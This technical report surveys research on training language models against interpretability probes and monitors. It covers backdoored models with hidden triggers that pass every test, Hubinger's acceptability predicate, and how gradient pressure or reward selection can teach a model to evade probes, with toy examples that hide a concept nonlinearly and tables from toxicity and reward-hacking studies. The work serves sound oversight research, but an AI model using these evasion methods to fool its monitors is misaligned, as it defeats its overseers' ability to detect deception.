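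A model that misbehaves only on certain inputs is harder to catch. Hubinger repeats an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factored. No tester can write that input, so the model passes every test, but it could misbehave in use if someone publishes the factors. During training, it behaves exactly like a model without the trigger. Inspecting the model's internals could in principle reveal the difference, and the developer could then restrict training to models that pass the inspection.

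### Hubinger's acceptability predicate

Hubinger expects a model that is already deceptive to be very hard to inspect, so he proposes looking for something that rules out deception in advance. An acceptability predicate is a yes-or-no property of models, chosen so that no model with the property is deceptive. His usual example is myopia, which here means roughly that a model cares only about short-term results. Such a property must satisfy two basic conditions:

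- every acceptable model is safe, at least in the sense of not being deceptive;
- whenever a safe model passes inspection, it really is acceptable.

The second condition does not cover unsafe models, because a deceptive model might fool the inspector. Training must therefore never reach an unsafe model. Hubinger wants a buffer of models that are still safe but fail inspection or lack the property, wide enough that no single training step can cross it. Within the buffer, the gradient should always point back towards acceptable models. He also requires the best model that passes inspection to be almost as good at its task as the best safe model. This requirement limits the approximation error that Dziugaite and colleagues describe, but it conflicts with the wish for a wide buffer.

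He warns against skipping the predicate and penalising deception directly, because a model that hides its deception badly may just learn to hide it better. Success early in training doesn't show that the buffer will last, since a more capable model might become deceptive and conceal the deception at the same time.

A commenter objected that adding the predicate to the loss may only teach a model to appear acceptable. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz make a similar objection to training on readouts in general. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the check only needs to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, he argued, the model isn't trying to trick the inspector, and the only problem is gradient descent overfitting to the inspector's signal, which he considered solvable.

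Hubinger's reply assumes that the inspector faces a simpler model instead of a scheming one, but the toy network shows that a simpler model may be enough to defeat the inspection, since c can move from the second unit to the third without any intention to deceive. If an inspector looked for myopia with a single probe, training could produce a non-myopic model that passes, and that model might later become deceptive. The plan therefore depends on finding an early sign that is hard to produce falsely through training. Hubinger hopes myopia can be that sign, but he doesn't demonstrate that it can.

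### Tools that survive training

This plan needs a tool with robust-to-training transparency, which Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) defines as staying accurate after developers train directly on the tool's output. Suppose a tool correctly shows that a model has the goal of collecting gold coins, and a developer adds a loss term that rewards the model when the tool shows otherwise. If the tool is robust, training can't produce a model that still has this goal but in which the tool no longer detects it. The second-unit readout fails this test in both versions of the toy network.

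Hubinger distinguishes this from training-enforced transparency, where developers train a model so that their tools work on it, without aiming for any particular answer. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* describes an example called tree regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the complexity of the decision tree needed to approximate the network's predictions. Because that penalty isn't differentiable, a second network estimates it, and the researchers restart the second network when the main one has drifted too far. The penalty depends on the network's predictions, so it restricts which functions the network can learn, unlike the second-unit readout.

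He also separates best-case from worst-case properties. A best-case property concerns a part the researcher has picked out, such as what one attention head does. A worst-case property concerns the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain algorithm anywhere. "The second unit does not report c" is a best-case claim, and training made it true in the three-unit network. The developer wanted the worst-case claim that c is nowhere in the network, which was false. Safety mostly requires worst-case claims, because knowing that one part is harmless doesn't show that no part is dangerous.

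At the time, Hubinger considered progress on tools that survive training "essentially nonexistent", even for best-case properties. He guessed that gradient descent would be an easier adversary than a deceptive model because it takes small local steps that researchers might learn to follow. But he acknowledged that gradient descent has more direct access to a model's internals than the model does, and uses far more computation.

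### From one probe to every linear probe

One way to strengthen the constraint is to require that no linear probe on a layer can detect the concept. *LEACE* (2023) proves that, for a concept with a finite number of classes, no linear predictor does better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every class, or equivalently, every activation has zero covariance with the concept. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual one for training classifiers. The theorem also yields a formula for the smallest edit to a set of activations that removes all linearly readable information about a concept.

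In the toy network, the condition would require all three units to have zero covariance with c. Moving c to the third unit no longer works, because a probe can read it there. The output is a weighted sum of the units, so it must also have zero covariance with c and can't remain x + 2c. The best the network can do is output x, which raises the average squared error from 0 to 4. Constraining every linear probe of this layer therefore restricts the function the network can learn, whereas constraining a single probe restricted only the weights.

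The argument works because the output head is itself a set of linear readouts of the last layer. Language models have the same structure, and *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows how far a language model's outputs determine its last layer. Two models that assign exactly the same probabilities to every next token can still differ internally. But if their last layers have the same number of activations and both models satisfy a diversity condition, an invertible linear map relates those layers. The condition requires that the activations vary in every direction, and that the differences between the output weights for different tokens also cover every direction.

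Under these assumptions, a concept that a linear probe can read from one model's last layer can also be read linearly from the other's, though this may require a new probe. The old probe may read something else, as it did when the two-unit network swapped x and c. The three-unit network could silence its readout because it violated the diversity condition: its third unit was always zero, and a single output can't span three dimensions. Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models that don't satisfy the condition, but there the linear map applies only to the components of the activations that affect the outputs, and the other components can change freely.

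Their theorem covers only the last layer, and most probes read earlier ones. Nonlinear layers follow those, so a network can hide a concept there from every linear probe and still use it. Let s be +1 if a message has an even number of words and −1 if it has an odd number, and suppose that s is equally likely to be either, whatever the values of x and c. An earlier layer could hold

h = (x, s, s·c).

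Honest and deceptive messages have the same average activations, since s and s·c average zero for both. *LEACE* proves that when these averages match, no linear probe for c does better than a constant guess. A later layer can still multiply the second and third units to get s·s·c = c, and the network again outputs x + 2c. A nonlinear probe could make the same calculation if it were capable of finding it.

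*LEACE* gives a reason to hope that linear methods are enough in practice, since earlier research found that networks often represent features linearly. But that research studied networks that hadn't been trained to avoid linear probes, so it isn't strong evidence about how a network trained to avoid them would represent features.

The strongest version of the constraint would remove all information about c from the activations, so that no probe could recover it. Later layers can't restore information that an earlier layer has lost, so if the activations for all tokens at one layer contain no information about c, the output can't depend on it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that complete removal is possible for variables with finitely many values, under certain assumptions, whenever the original data can take more distinct values than the concept. This result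 concerns what a suitable transformation could do, whereas a developer who trains against a series of nonlinear probes knows only that those probes failed to recover c.

Complete removal may also be the wrong goal. A language model that helps people recognise scams has to represent whether a message is deceptive, and a constraint that removed this information would make it worse at this. The developer wants to prevent the model from deceiving people, and so needs a readout that distinguishes the model's own deception from its knowledge of deception in general.

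## Which uses of a readout change what gradient descent does

When more than one model satisfies a readout constraint, the one that training produces depends on the gradient. The same probe score contributes one gradient if the developer differentiates it, a different gradient if the developer uses it as a reward, and none if the developer only looks at it.

### Two terms in the gradient

Let θ stand for all of a model's weights, y for a text that the model samples in response to some prompt, and π_θ(y) for the probability of that text. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward R depends only on the text. If the reward includes a probe score from the model's own activations, it also depends on θ, because new weights produce different activations for the same text. The expected reward is

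J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) × R(y, θ), summed over all texts y.

By the product rule, each item in the sum has the gradient R × ∇π_θ + π_θ × ∇R, where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. Since ∇π_θ equals π_θ × ∇log π_θ, both parts are averages over the texts that the model samples:

∇J = E[R(y, θ) × ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇R(y, θ)].

The part with ∇log π_θ, the text term, applies indirect pressure by making well-rewarded texts more likely at the expense of others. The part with ∇R, the readout term, applies direct pressure by changing the activations so that the same text scores better.

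The formula predates the debate about readouts. Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, note that when a reward depends on the parameters, the usual expression gains a term for the reward's own gradient. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, prove a general version for any system that combines smooth operations with random sampling. In their terms, a sampled value blocks the path of derivatives from the weights to whatever comes after it. Sampled tokens therefore block the path to a grader that reads only the text. But with a probe on the live model, there is also a path from the weights through the activations to the score, with no sampling step along it.

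Training with a differentiated loss follows that path. When Wehner and Fritz added λ × p to their loss, the text came from a dataset rather than from the model, so an update could lower p on a given comment only by changing the activations the comment produced. The developer hopes the changed activations will also lead to more civil answers later. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay that favours some forms of training on interpretability tools, predicts that this kind of loss will fail. It argues that many parts of a model contribute to a behaviour like reward hacking, while the probe reads one direction, and that gradient descent can rotate one representation slightly much more easily than it can change large circuits.

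Standard policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, computes only the text term. It treats the reward as a constant and multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by it. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (2026) states the underlying assumption that the weights affect the expected reward only through the policy's choices. A live readout breaks this assumption, so the algorithm no longer follows the full gradient of its objective. Activations that evade the probe would still raise J, but no term in the update pushes the weights toward producing them.

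Leaving out the readout term is sometimes harmless, as with the KL penalty. This penalty also depends on the weights, since it subtracts β × log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)) from the reward, where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the penalty's strength. But its readout term, −β × E[∇log π_θ(y)], is always zero because the probabilities of all texts add up to 1. This reasoning doesn't apply to a probe score, so its readout term can be nonzero.

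### What the omitted term would do

A model with two adjustable weights shows the difference. Weight a sets the chance of cheating, q = sigmoid(a). Weight m shifts the activations against the probe's direction on cheating answers, and the next layer undoes the shift, so m never affects the text. The probe's score on a cheating answer is p = sigmoid(1 − m). Cheating earns 1 − 2p and honest work earns 0.5, which gives

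J = q × (1 − 2p) + (1 − q) × 0.5.

With both weights at zero, the model cheats half the time and p is about 0.73. The gradient of J is about −0.24 for a and +0.20 for m. Policy-gradient training changes only a, because the probability of each answer doesn't depend on m. The probe keeps working, the reward is −0.46 for cheating and 0.5 for honest work, and the model gradually stops cheating.

Now suppose the developer follows the full gradient in small steps. The chance of cheating at first falls from 50 to about 19 percent, but m is rising. When m reaches about 2.1, p has fallen to 0.25 and cheating earns as much as honest work. As m rises further, cheating earns more than honest work, and its probability climbs towards 100 percent while the probe's score falls towards zero.

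The example includes a weight whose only effect is to evade the probe. Real models may not have such a weight, but the toy networks in the previous sections suggest that gradient descent can use spare directions in a layer the same way.

### The proof in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, and its limits

In an appendix to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for language models trained by reinforcement learning in which a probe penalty lowers the reward. A policy-gradient method computes how far the reward for each rollout (one complete sampled response) is above or below the average, then multiplies the gradient of the rollout's log-probability by that difference, called the advantage. The penalty changes the advantage, but derivatives flow only through the log-probabilities, so no gradient passes through the probe. The penalty can therefore make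 a rollout that triggers the probe less likely, but it does not directly push the model to write the same rollout with different activations.

With the weights fixed, a given text always produces the same activations and therefore the same probe score. A batch of rollouts never contains one text encoded in two ways, so selection between rollouts can't favor the encoding that the probe misses.

The proof covers policy-gradient methods whose reward is a single number. These include the methods widely used for language models, but not all of reinforcement learning. Schulman and colleagues mention deterministic policy gradients, which do use derivatives along the path from weights to reward. Baxter and Bartlett describe a slow alternative that adjusts each weight in turn and measures the effect on expected reward. With a live readout in the reward, those measurements would include both terms,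 as would any search that perturbs the weights and keeps the best-scoring version. Even with a policy-gradient method, derivatives pass through the probe if the program leaves the score connected to the weights and differentiates the whole expression.

A more important limit concerns side effects. Let s(z) be the sum inside the probe's sigmoid, w·h + b, when the model processes some text z. After one small update on a rollout y, s changes by roughly

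Δs(z) ≈ η × A(y) × [∇s(z) · ∇log π_θ(y)],

where η is the step size and A(y) is the advantage. The product in brackets is zero if the weights that affect the probability of y have no effect on s(z). The two-weight model had this property by construction. In a language model the same weights serve many purposes, so training on text almost always moves the probe's score as well. The proof shows that the algorithm doesn't aim this drift at the probe, and says nothing about how large it is or where it leads.

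Although each update contains only the text term, accidental changes to the activations could still add up to evasion of the readout over many updates. Suppose one update lowers the readout's score on one kind of cheating as a side effect. From the next update on, rollouts with that kind of cheating get more reward and become more common, and training on them may push the activations further in the same direction.

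The evidence on whether this happens conflicts. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations drifted during ordinary reinforcement learning and that a probe penalty didn't make the drift larger. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that ordinary reward penalties were enough to produce evasion in the activations. It measures drift as the difference between the probe's scores on the trained and base models' activations. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first exploited errors that the probe already made on the base model. Its activations shifted only after reward hacking had become its dominant behaviour. That order fits the feedback described above but doesn't prove it. The finding is compatible with the proof, which concerns the terms in an update, but it means that the proof alone doesn't guarantee that a live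 probe will stay accurate.

Indirect pressure on a language model is also less contained than in the arrangement Byrnes takes from the brain. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* depends on the reward never updating the belief system that the readout measures. Policy-gradient training does update the layers the probe reads, as a differentiated loss would, though for a different reason.

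### Scoring with a frozen copy

Frozen-copy scoring removes the readout term from the objective itself. The copy has fixed weights θ₀, so the reward is

R(y) = g(h₀(y)),

where h₀(y) stands for the activations that the copy computes while reading y, and g is the probe. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on θ. The readout term is zero, and the text term is the whole gradient. Two policies that assign the same probabilities to every text must earn the same expected reward, whatever happens inside them.

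In this case the readout counts as supervision of outputs in the strict sense. Like a reward model, the copy and its probe together map a text to a number, and the number would be the same if a person had typed the text. Prasad and colleagues point out that the model supplying the activations could even be different from the one being trained. They use interpretability to build the grader efficiently, from features that a model already has. Wehner and Fritz's preference pairs also count as output supervision, as does filtering a fixed dataset by probe score.

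One drawback is that the frozen copy must give Nanda's two honest models the same score if they write the same words, even though one is routinely honest and the other is honest only because it noticed that it was in training. The copy's activations show how the original model processes the text, not what the trained model was computing when it wrote it. A live readout depends on θ, so it can in principle distinguish the two models, but it can also drift.

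### Thirty-two rollouts

The strength of indirect pressure depends on which mistakes the probe makes. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives an example from the start of training against a reward-hacking probe, in which the probe flags 16 of 32 rollouts. Because the probe is accurate, nearly all the unflagged rollouts are honest, and training mostly reinforces honesty. The essay's general principle is that reinforcement learning selects from variation that already exists. If 99 percent of the variation in the score comes from whether the model cheats and 1 percent from the probe's errors, and both are about equally easy to learn, training should reduce cheating much faster than it increases the probe's errors.

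Suppose that 16 of the 32 rollouts cheat, and that the probe catches 90 percent of cheats and never flags honest work. An undetected cheat gets a reward of 1, honest work gets 0.5, and a flagged rollout gets 0. On average, the probe catches 14.4 cheats and misses 1.6.

If the probe misses cheats at random, with every kind equally likely to escape, cheating earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 on average. The average reward in the batch is (1.6 + 8) / 32 = 0.3. Honest rollouts score 0.2 above that average, flagged cheats 0.3 below it, and the few missed cheats 0.7 above it. The differences for all 16 cheats add up to 1.6 × 0.7 − 14.4 × 0.3 = −3.2, so the update makes cheating less likely. With these rewards, a probe with random misses would discourage cheating as long as it caught more than half of the cheats.

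Now suppose the cheats that the probe misses have something in common. For instance, the model might describe a hard-coded answer as a lookup table, and the probe might never flag that description. Rollouts with this description make up 5 percent of the batch and always receive a reward of 1, while all other cheats receive 0.

We can follow both cases over time with a simplified version of policy-gradient training. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of rollout by e raised to that kind's average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

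| Rounds | Cheating, if misses are random | Cheating, if misses share a style | Flagged rollouts, if misses share a style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 31% | 38% | 21% |
| 5 | 12% | 56% | 3% |
| 10 | 2% | 94% | under 0.1% |

The two cases look similar for the first two rounds. Most cheats are still the kind the probe flags, so training removes them quickly, as the essay predicts. Once they are gone, reward differs only between honest work and the cheating style that the probe misses, which earns twice as much. A developer who watches only the share of flagged rollouts sees steady improvement. But the share of all cheats that the probe catches falls from 90 percent to almost nothing, although neither the probe nor the activations for each text have changed. Frozen-copy scoring would give the same table.

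The essay grants that its argument probably fails against a superintelligence that actively works out how to defeat the probe. The example applies even to a model that doesn't reason about the probe, as long as the model already occasionally uses a style that consistently escapes the probe and training can make that style more frequent.

A KL penalty limits how far the style can spread. In this simplified setting, the best policy under a penalty of strength β has the same shares as the unpenalized process after 1/β rounds, so β = 0.5 matches the row for two rounds and β = 0.1 matches the row for ten. The style overtakes honest work when β falls below about 0.22. A harsher penalty on flagged rollouts wouldn't help here, because the probe never flags the style. It would help if the probe gave the style even a slightly raised score, as real probes often might. Rewarding honest work as much as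 an undetected cheat would remove the style's advantage, which illustrates Nanda's point about the path of least resistance.

### Inspecting and rejecting

A readout that a developer only looks at adds neither term to the gradient, but it can still affect the model if the developer acts on what it shows. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* describes a careful way to do this, in which the developer tracks a readout for reward hacking during reinforcement learning and stops the run when it rises. The developer then looks at the tasks where the readout rose and finds out how the model was exploiting them. After repairing those tasks and any others with the same flaw, the developer rewinds the model to a point before the rise and continues training. The commenter accepts that the model might also learn a hack that the readout can't detect, but only by chance, because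 nothing in the training rewards it for escaping detection.

Chance matters more if the developer repeats the procedure many times. Each time the readout flags a continuation, the developer rewinds and discards it, so the run goes on only from continuations that the readout doesn't flag. This is selection on the readout, as in MacDermott's proposal to discard finished models that fail a test. It is far weaker than a gradient, because one decision covers a whole stretch of training instead of adjusting every weight. But *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* acknowledges that real validation is not purely random search. Developers use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, so they can overfit to a validation set, though much less than to training data.

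Another commenter on the same essay offers a formula for comparing rejection with training. Suppose a company's usual method produces an aligned model with probability p_a, a misaligned model that the readout catches with probability p_c, and a misaligned model that it misses with probability p_u. If the company keeps training new models until one passes, the result is misaligned with probability

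p_u / (1 − p_c).

With p_a = 10 percent, p_c = 81 percent and p_u = 9 percent, the formula gives 9 / 19, or about 47 percent. Training on the readout is then better only if it leaves less than a 47 percent chance of a misaligned model that the readout misses. The essay's writer replied that this is the wrong comparison, because it treats a model as wholly aligned or wholly misaligned, whereas training changes how often a single model misbehaves. The formula is more suited to concerns about hidden goals than about occasional cheating.

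### Refreshing the probe

A frozen probe always pushes activations in the same direction. The derivative of p with respect to the activations is p(1 − p) × w, so each update pushes them against w, and a constant shift lowers the score on every text. Refitting the probe cancels that shift. If all activations move by −c × w, the new fit can keep the same w and raise b by c × (w·w), which restores every score. To do well against a refitted probe, the model has to bring harmful and harmless activations closer together along whichever direction the new fit finds.

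Nanda and a commenter disagree about this pressure in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda expected it to eventually make models hard to probe, while the commenter saw no reason why shifts that a refitted probe can follow should lead to one that it can't. By the theorem in *LEACE*, a shift would defeat every refitted linear probe only if it made the average activations for harmful and harmless text the same. A model could reach that point by no longer producing or representing harmful content, which might be acceptable, or by encoding the distinction nonlinearly, which is what Nanda fears.

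Two papers have since tested this. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* starts from chat models that lack a refusal mechanism, in some cases because the researchers removed it. It trains them against a harmfulness probe, with a KL penalty, in three ways: keeping the probe frozen, continuing to train it, or fitting a new one from scratch at every step. With the frozen probe, the models stayed capable but their answers remained largely harmful, because training had shifted the models' activations across the probe's fixed boundary. Updating the probe by either method substantially reduced harmful answers and made the models modestly less useful. These models tended to reinterpret a harmful request as a harmless one or change the subject. After training, a newly fitted linear probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer.

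*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes the same three arrangements with the same outcome, so it is probably part of the same line of work rather than an independent replication. It adds that the refreshed probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees. A probe at 90 degrees to the original measures a direction that the original doesn't, so the old probe would have given no information about the new encoding.

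These results count against Nanda's worry, at least for harmfulness in models that had an easy alternative. The models could satisfy the probe by writing about something harmless, so training put little pressure on them to encode harmfulness nonlinearly. A task where honest work earns much less reward might give different results. It is also unclear what the surviving probes detect. In one example, a trained model answered a harmful request with a dessert recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The probe could still detect the dangerous topic, which is useful for monitoring, but that isn't the same as detecting a model's own harmful intent.

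Refitting the readout matters less when it only sets the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodically refitting the probe made little difference to how honest their models became, as one would expect if no gradient pushes activations across the probe's boundary.

A commenter on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* suggested differentiating through the fitting of the probe. Ordinary refreshing holds the probe fixed during each update and refits it afterwards, whereas the proposed loss includes the probe's dependence on the activations it was fitted to. For example, a simple probe might use the difference between the average honest and average dishonest activations as its direction, and the midpoint between those averages as its boundary. Shifting all activations by the same amount also shifts the midpoint and leaves every score unchanged,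 so the gradient for such a shift is zero. The commenter acknowledged that nonlinear encodings would still defeat the scheme, and offered no experiment.

Wehner and Fritz also tried an ensemble, which is a simpler way to cover more directions. With ten linear probes in the loss, direct pressure can point anywhere in the ten-dimensional space their directions span. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, most directions remain unmeasured.

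### Editing activations

An edit during training changes the gradient without giving the model a score to improve. To remove a concept with direction u, a vector of length 1, the developer replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (u·h) × u.

Layers above the edit then receive nothing along u. Backpropagation through the edit also removes the gradient's component along u, so the weights below get no signal to strengthen or weaken the concept in that direction. Training has to fit the data using the remaining directions. Concept ablation fine-tuning uses this to steer how a model generalises from its data. Making the concept harder to detect can't lower the loss, because the loss doesn't include a detector. The model can still use a second copy of the concept in another direction or layer if that helps fit the data.

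Adding a direction during training changes how much the model has left to learn. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, its output is θ + v, where v is the edit, and the loss is (θ + v − 1)², so the target output is 1. Without an edit, the gradient at θ = 0 is −2, and training raises θ to 1. If the developer adds v = 1 during training, the output is already correct, the gradient is zero, and θ stays at 0. The model then doesn't show the trait once the developer removes the edit. With v = −1, training has to raise θ to 2, and removing the edit leaves the trait stronger than the target. These results depend on v representing the right concept. If the edit supplies only part of what training rewards, the model will learn the rest as usual.

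| Use of the readout | What it adds to training | What stays free to move |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection only | Nothing, unless the developer changes the training in response | Everything that ordinary training can change |
| Rejecting finished models | No gradient, but selection between runs | Faults that the readout misses |
| Frozen-copy scoring, preference labels, data filtering | The text term; the readout term is zero | All of the trained model's activations, and writing styles that the readout misjudges |
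| Live readout as a reward | The text term; the algorithm omits the readout term | Writing styles that the readout misjudges, and activations as a side effect |
| Frozen readout in the loss | Direct pressure along one fixed direction | All perpendicular directions, and later layers that can undo the shift |
| Refreshed readout in the loss | Direct pressure along each newly fitted direction | The direction of the concept, and encodings that the refitted probe can't read |
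| Editing activations | The ordinary loss, with one direction added or removed | Copies of the concept in other directions and layers |

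## Experiments that act on activations directly

Researchers had been training networks against probes for several years before the dispute about language models began. That work was mostly about fairness, and it already used the check that later studies rely on, which is to fit a new probe after training and see whether it can still detect the concept.

### Two older lines of work

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, wanted text classifiers whose decisions didn't depend on the writer's race, gender or age. A small recurrent network, the encoder, turned each tweet into a vector. A classifier used the vector for an unrelated task, such as predicting whether the tweet had originally contained a positive or a negative emoji. Another small network, the adversary, was trained to predict the demographic attribute from the same vector. The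 adversary kept training throughout, and its gradient was passed to the encoder with the sign reversed, so the encoder learned to produce vectors that made the adversary's predictions worse. In this report's terms, the adversary was a refreshed readout and the encoder was under direct pressure.

The data were balanced, so random guessing would be right half the time. Without an adversary, a network trained on the finished encoder's vectors recovered race with 64.5 percent accuracy when the main task was emoji sentiment, and 71.5 percent when it was predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. Adding the adversary seemed to solve the problem, because the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 percent and stayed there.

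Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new network, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the finished encoder's vectors for the same tweets. It recovered race with 56.0 percent accuracy for the sentiment task and 63.1 percent for the mention task, gender with 58.5 percent, and age with 57.3 percent. Training against the adversary had therefore removed only some of the information, although the adversary's score suggested that it had removed all of it.

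Strengthening the adversary with a larger network or a heavier weight helped in some settings and not in others. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the recovery of race on the sentiment task from 56.0 to 54.8 percent, but with ten, the encoder could no longer learn its main task. Restarting the adversary from new random weights at intervals didn't improve the results further. Overfitting didn't explain the gap, since new networks could also recover the attributes from the tweets used in the adversarial training.

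Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, go further and turn hidden units into labelled outputs. The developer trains one layer to predict concepts that people have labelled, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The network computes its final answer from those units alone, so it can't bypass the readout as it could with an ordinary probe. A person can also correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes.

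The labelled units can still carry more information than their labels. A unit for "red wing" outputs a number between 0 and 1, and any number near 1 counts as yes. If the unit gives 0.99 for red-winged birds of one species and 0.93 for those of another, both answers are correct, but the next layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that concept units do encode information beyond their labels, and that natural remedies don't fully prevent it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, cites that paper and a related one for the warning that a model could route its computation around the part of its activations that a developer monitors.

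### A toxicity probe in two kinds of training

Wehner and Fritz used the same kind of probe both in a loss and in preference training, so their study allows a comparison of direct and indirect pressure. The comparison is rough because the two methods also differ in their data and objectives.

They used Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google. They chose a version without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever gave toxic answers. Each prompt asked the model to respond to a toxic comment from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments. A text classifier scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. They fitted probes at all 34 layers and kept layer 20, where the probes best separated toxic from civil answers.

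Ten probes fitted to different samples had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, where 1 means identical directions. Many different directions in one layer can therefore detect toxicity about equally well. This helps anyone who wants spare detectors, but it also means that pressure along one probe's direction has little effect on most of the others.

The supervised fine-tuning runs used 10,000 toxic comments, with the probe penalty in the loss. When Wehner and Fritz used ten probes, they applied them in turn. They compared these runs with one that had no penalty, and the preference runs with one in which the text classifier, rather than the probe, chose the pairs.

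Afterwards, Wehner and Fritz counted toxic answers to 100 new prompts and tested the probes used in training, two held-out probes, and two new probes fitted to the finished model. They report AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen toxic answer higher than a randomly chosen civil one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Toxic answers | AUC of training probes | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
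|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs chosen by text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

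Before training, 22 or 23 percent of the model's answers were toxic. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised this to 38 percent, or to 35 percent with the penalty. On 100 prompts, that is a difference of three answers, which could easily be chance. Results also varied between runs. In the appendix, another run without a penalty reached 40 percent, and another with ten probes and the same settings reached 37 percent instead of 35. Wehner and Fritz also tried values of λ from 1 to 1,000 with three ways of combining the ten probes. Toxicity was slightly lower at 1,000 than at 1 for one of these and slightly higher for the other two, so a much heavier penalty didn't reliably reduce toxicity.

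The penalty did affect the probes. When the loss included one probe, that probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 for training probes in the run without a penalty. New probes worked as well as before. Wehner and Fritz think that fine-tuning lowered the scores in general but mostly kept their order.

AUC doesn't reflect this kind of change because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two toxic answers score 0.9 and 0.8 before training, and two civil ones score 0.2 and 0.1. After training, the toxic answers score 0.4 and 0.3, and the civil ones 0.05 and 0.02. The AUC is 1 both times, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 catches both toxic answers before training and neither afterwards. The developer can fix this by lowering the threshold, but needs labelled answers from the trained model to choose the new threshold.

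The preference runs went better. Training on pairs chosen by a probe cut toxicity from 23 percent to 14 or 15 percent, and all the probes stayed accurate. Toxicity fell further, to 11 percent, when the text classifier chose the pairs, but the probes became less accurate. The toxicity comparison is somewhat biased toward the text classifier, because the same classifier also scored the final answers.

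Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell chosen from rejected answers gives the model an incentive to keep the features that the probe detects. That explanation doesn't fit the procedure well, because in both cases the model received only pairs of texts and no signal about its activations. The difference must come from which texts the probe and the classifier selected, or from chance.

A new probe fitted to the finished model would normally do at least as well as an old one, but when the model had been trained on the classifier's pairs, the new probe did worse, with an AUC of 0.770 against 0.866. A shortage of toxic examples may explain part of the gap. If each new probe had 500 examples, like the original ones, only about 55 of those examples would have been toxic. Wehner and Fritz also ran each condition with a single random seed and warn that their results are noisy.

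Their most serious doubt is whether the preference training removed toxic reasoning, or whether the model still has detectable toxic representations and merely writes civil answers. Higher AUCs wouldn't settle this, because the labels came from the text. If the model reacted to a comment with something like an insult internally and then wrote a polite reply, the classifier would label the answer civil, and a probe that detected the insult would be marked wrong.

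They expect probes to be more useful for deception, which is much harder to see in a model's text than toxicity. But their experiment depended on a text classifier to label the probes' training data and measure the result. For deception, a researcher would need another way to know when the model was lying.

### Training activations to be readable

Dingeto applied direct pressure for the opposite purpose, to keep chosen information readable. Dingeto started from the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which score a description of an activation by how well another model can rebuild the activation from it. In descriptions from a released autoencoder, Dingeto replaced specific claims with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims measurably affected the reconstruction, a figure Dingeto calls a lower bound. Attempts to reward the describing model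 for better-supported claims raised the reward without improving the claims.

Dingeto therefore trained the model whose activations the autoencoder describes. The method, called RECAP, attaches linear heads to a hidden layer and trains them together with the model to predict facts that a program can compute from the text, such as which of 64 chosen words occurred recently. The loss is

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss of the heads.

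Because a head and a model can adapt to each other, Dingeto measured success only with new probes, fitted independently after training. In artificial stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, new probes could read all the chosen facts, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, new probes for the 64 words reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, against 0.77 to 0.80 without the heads. The loss rose by 0.010 nats, which Dingeto couldn't distinguish from zero across three seeds. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

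These heads are outputs in a fuller sense than the toxicity probe in Wehner and Fritz's loss, although both methods send a gradient through a linear readout into the activations. Dingeto's training rewards a head for correctly identifying which words occurred in the text, so it favors activations that keep the readout accurate. The toxicity penalty does not, because it rewards a low p whether the text is toxic or civil. Shifting all the activations against the probe therefore improves the toxicity loss, but the same shift would make a head for recent words less accurate and raise its loss.

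Even then, a low loss on the training heads could be misleading. With 512 words, most of them rare, the first version of the heads got a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and new probes showed that nothing in the model had become more readable. Giving rare and common cases equal weight in the loss fixed this.

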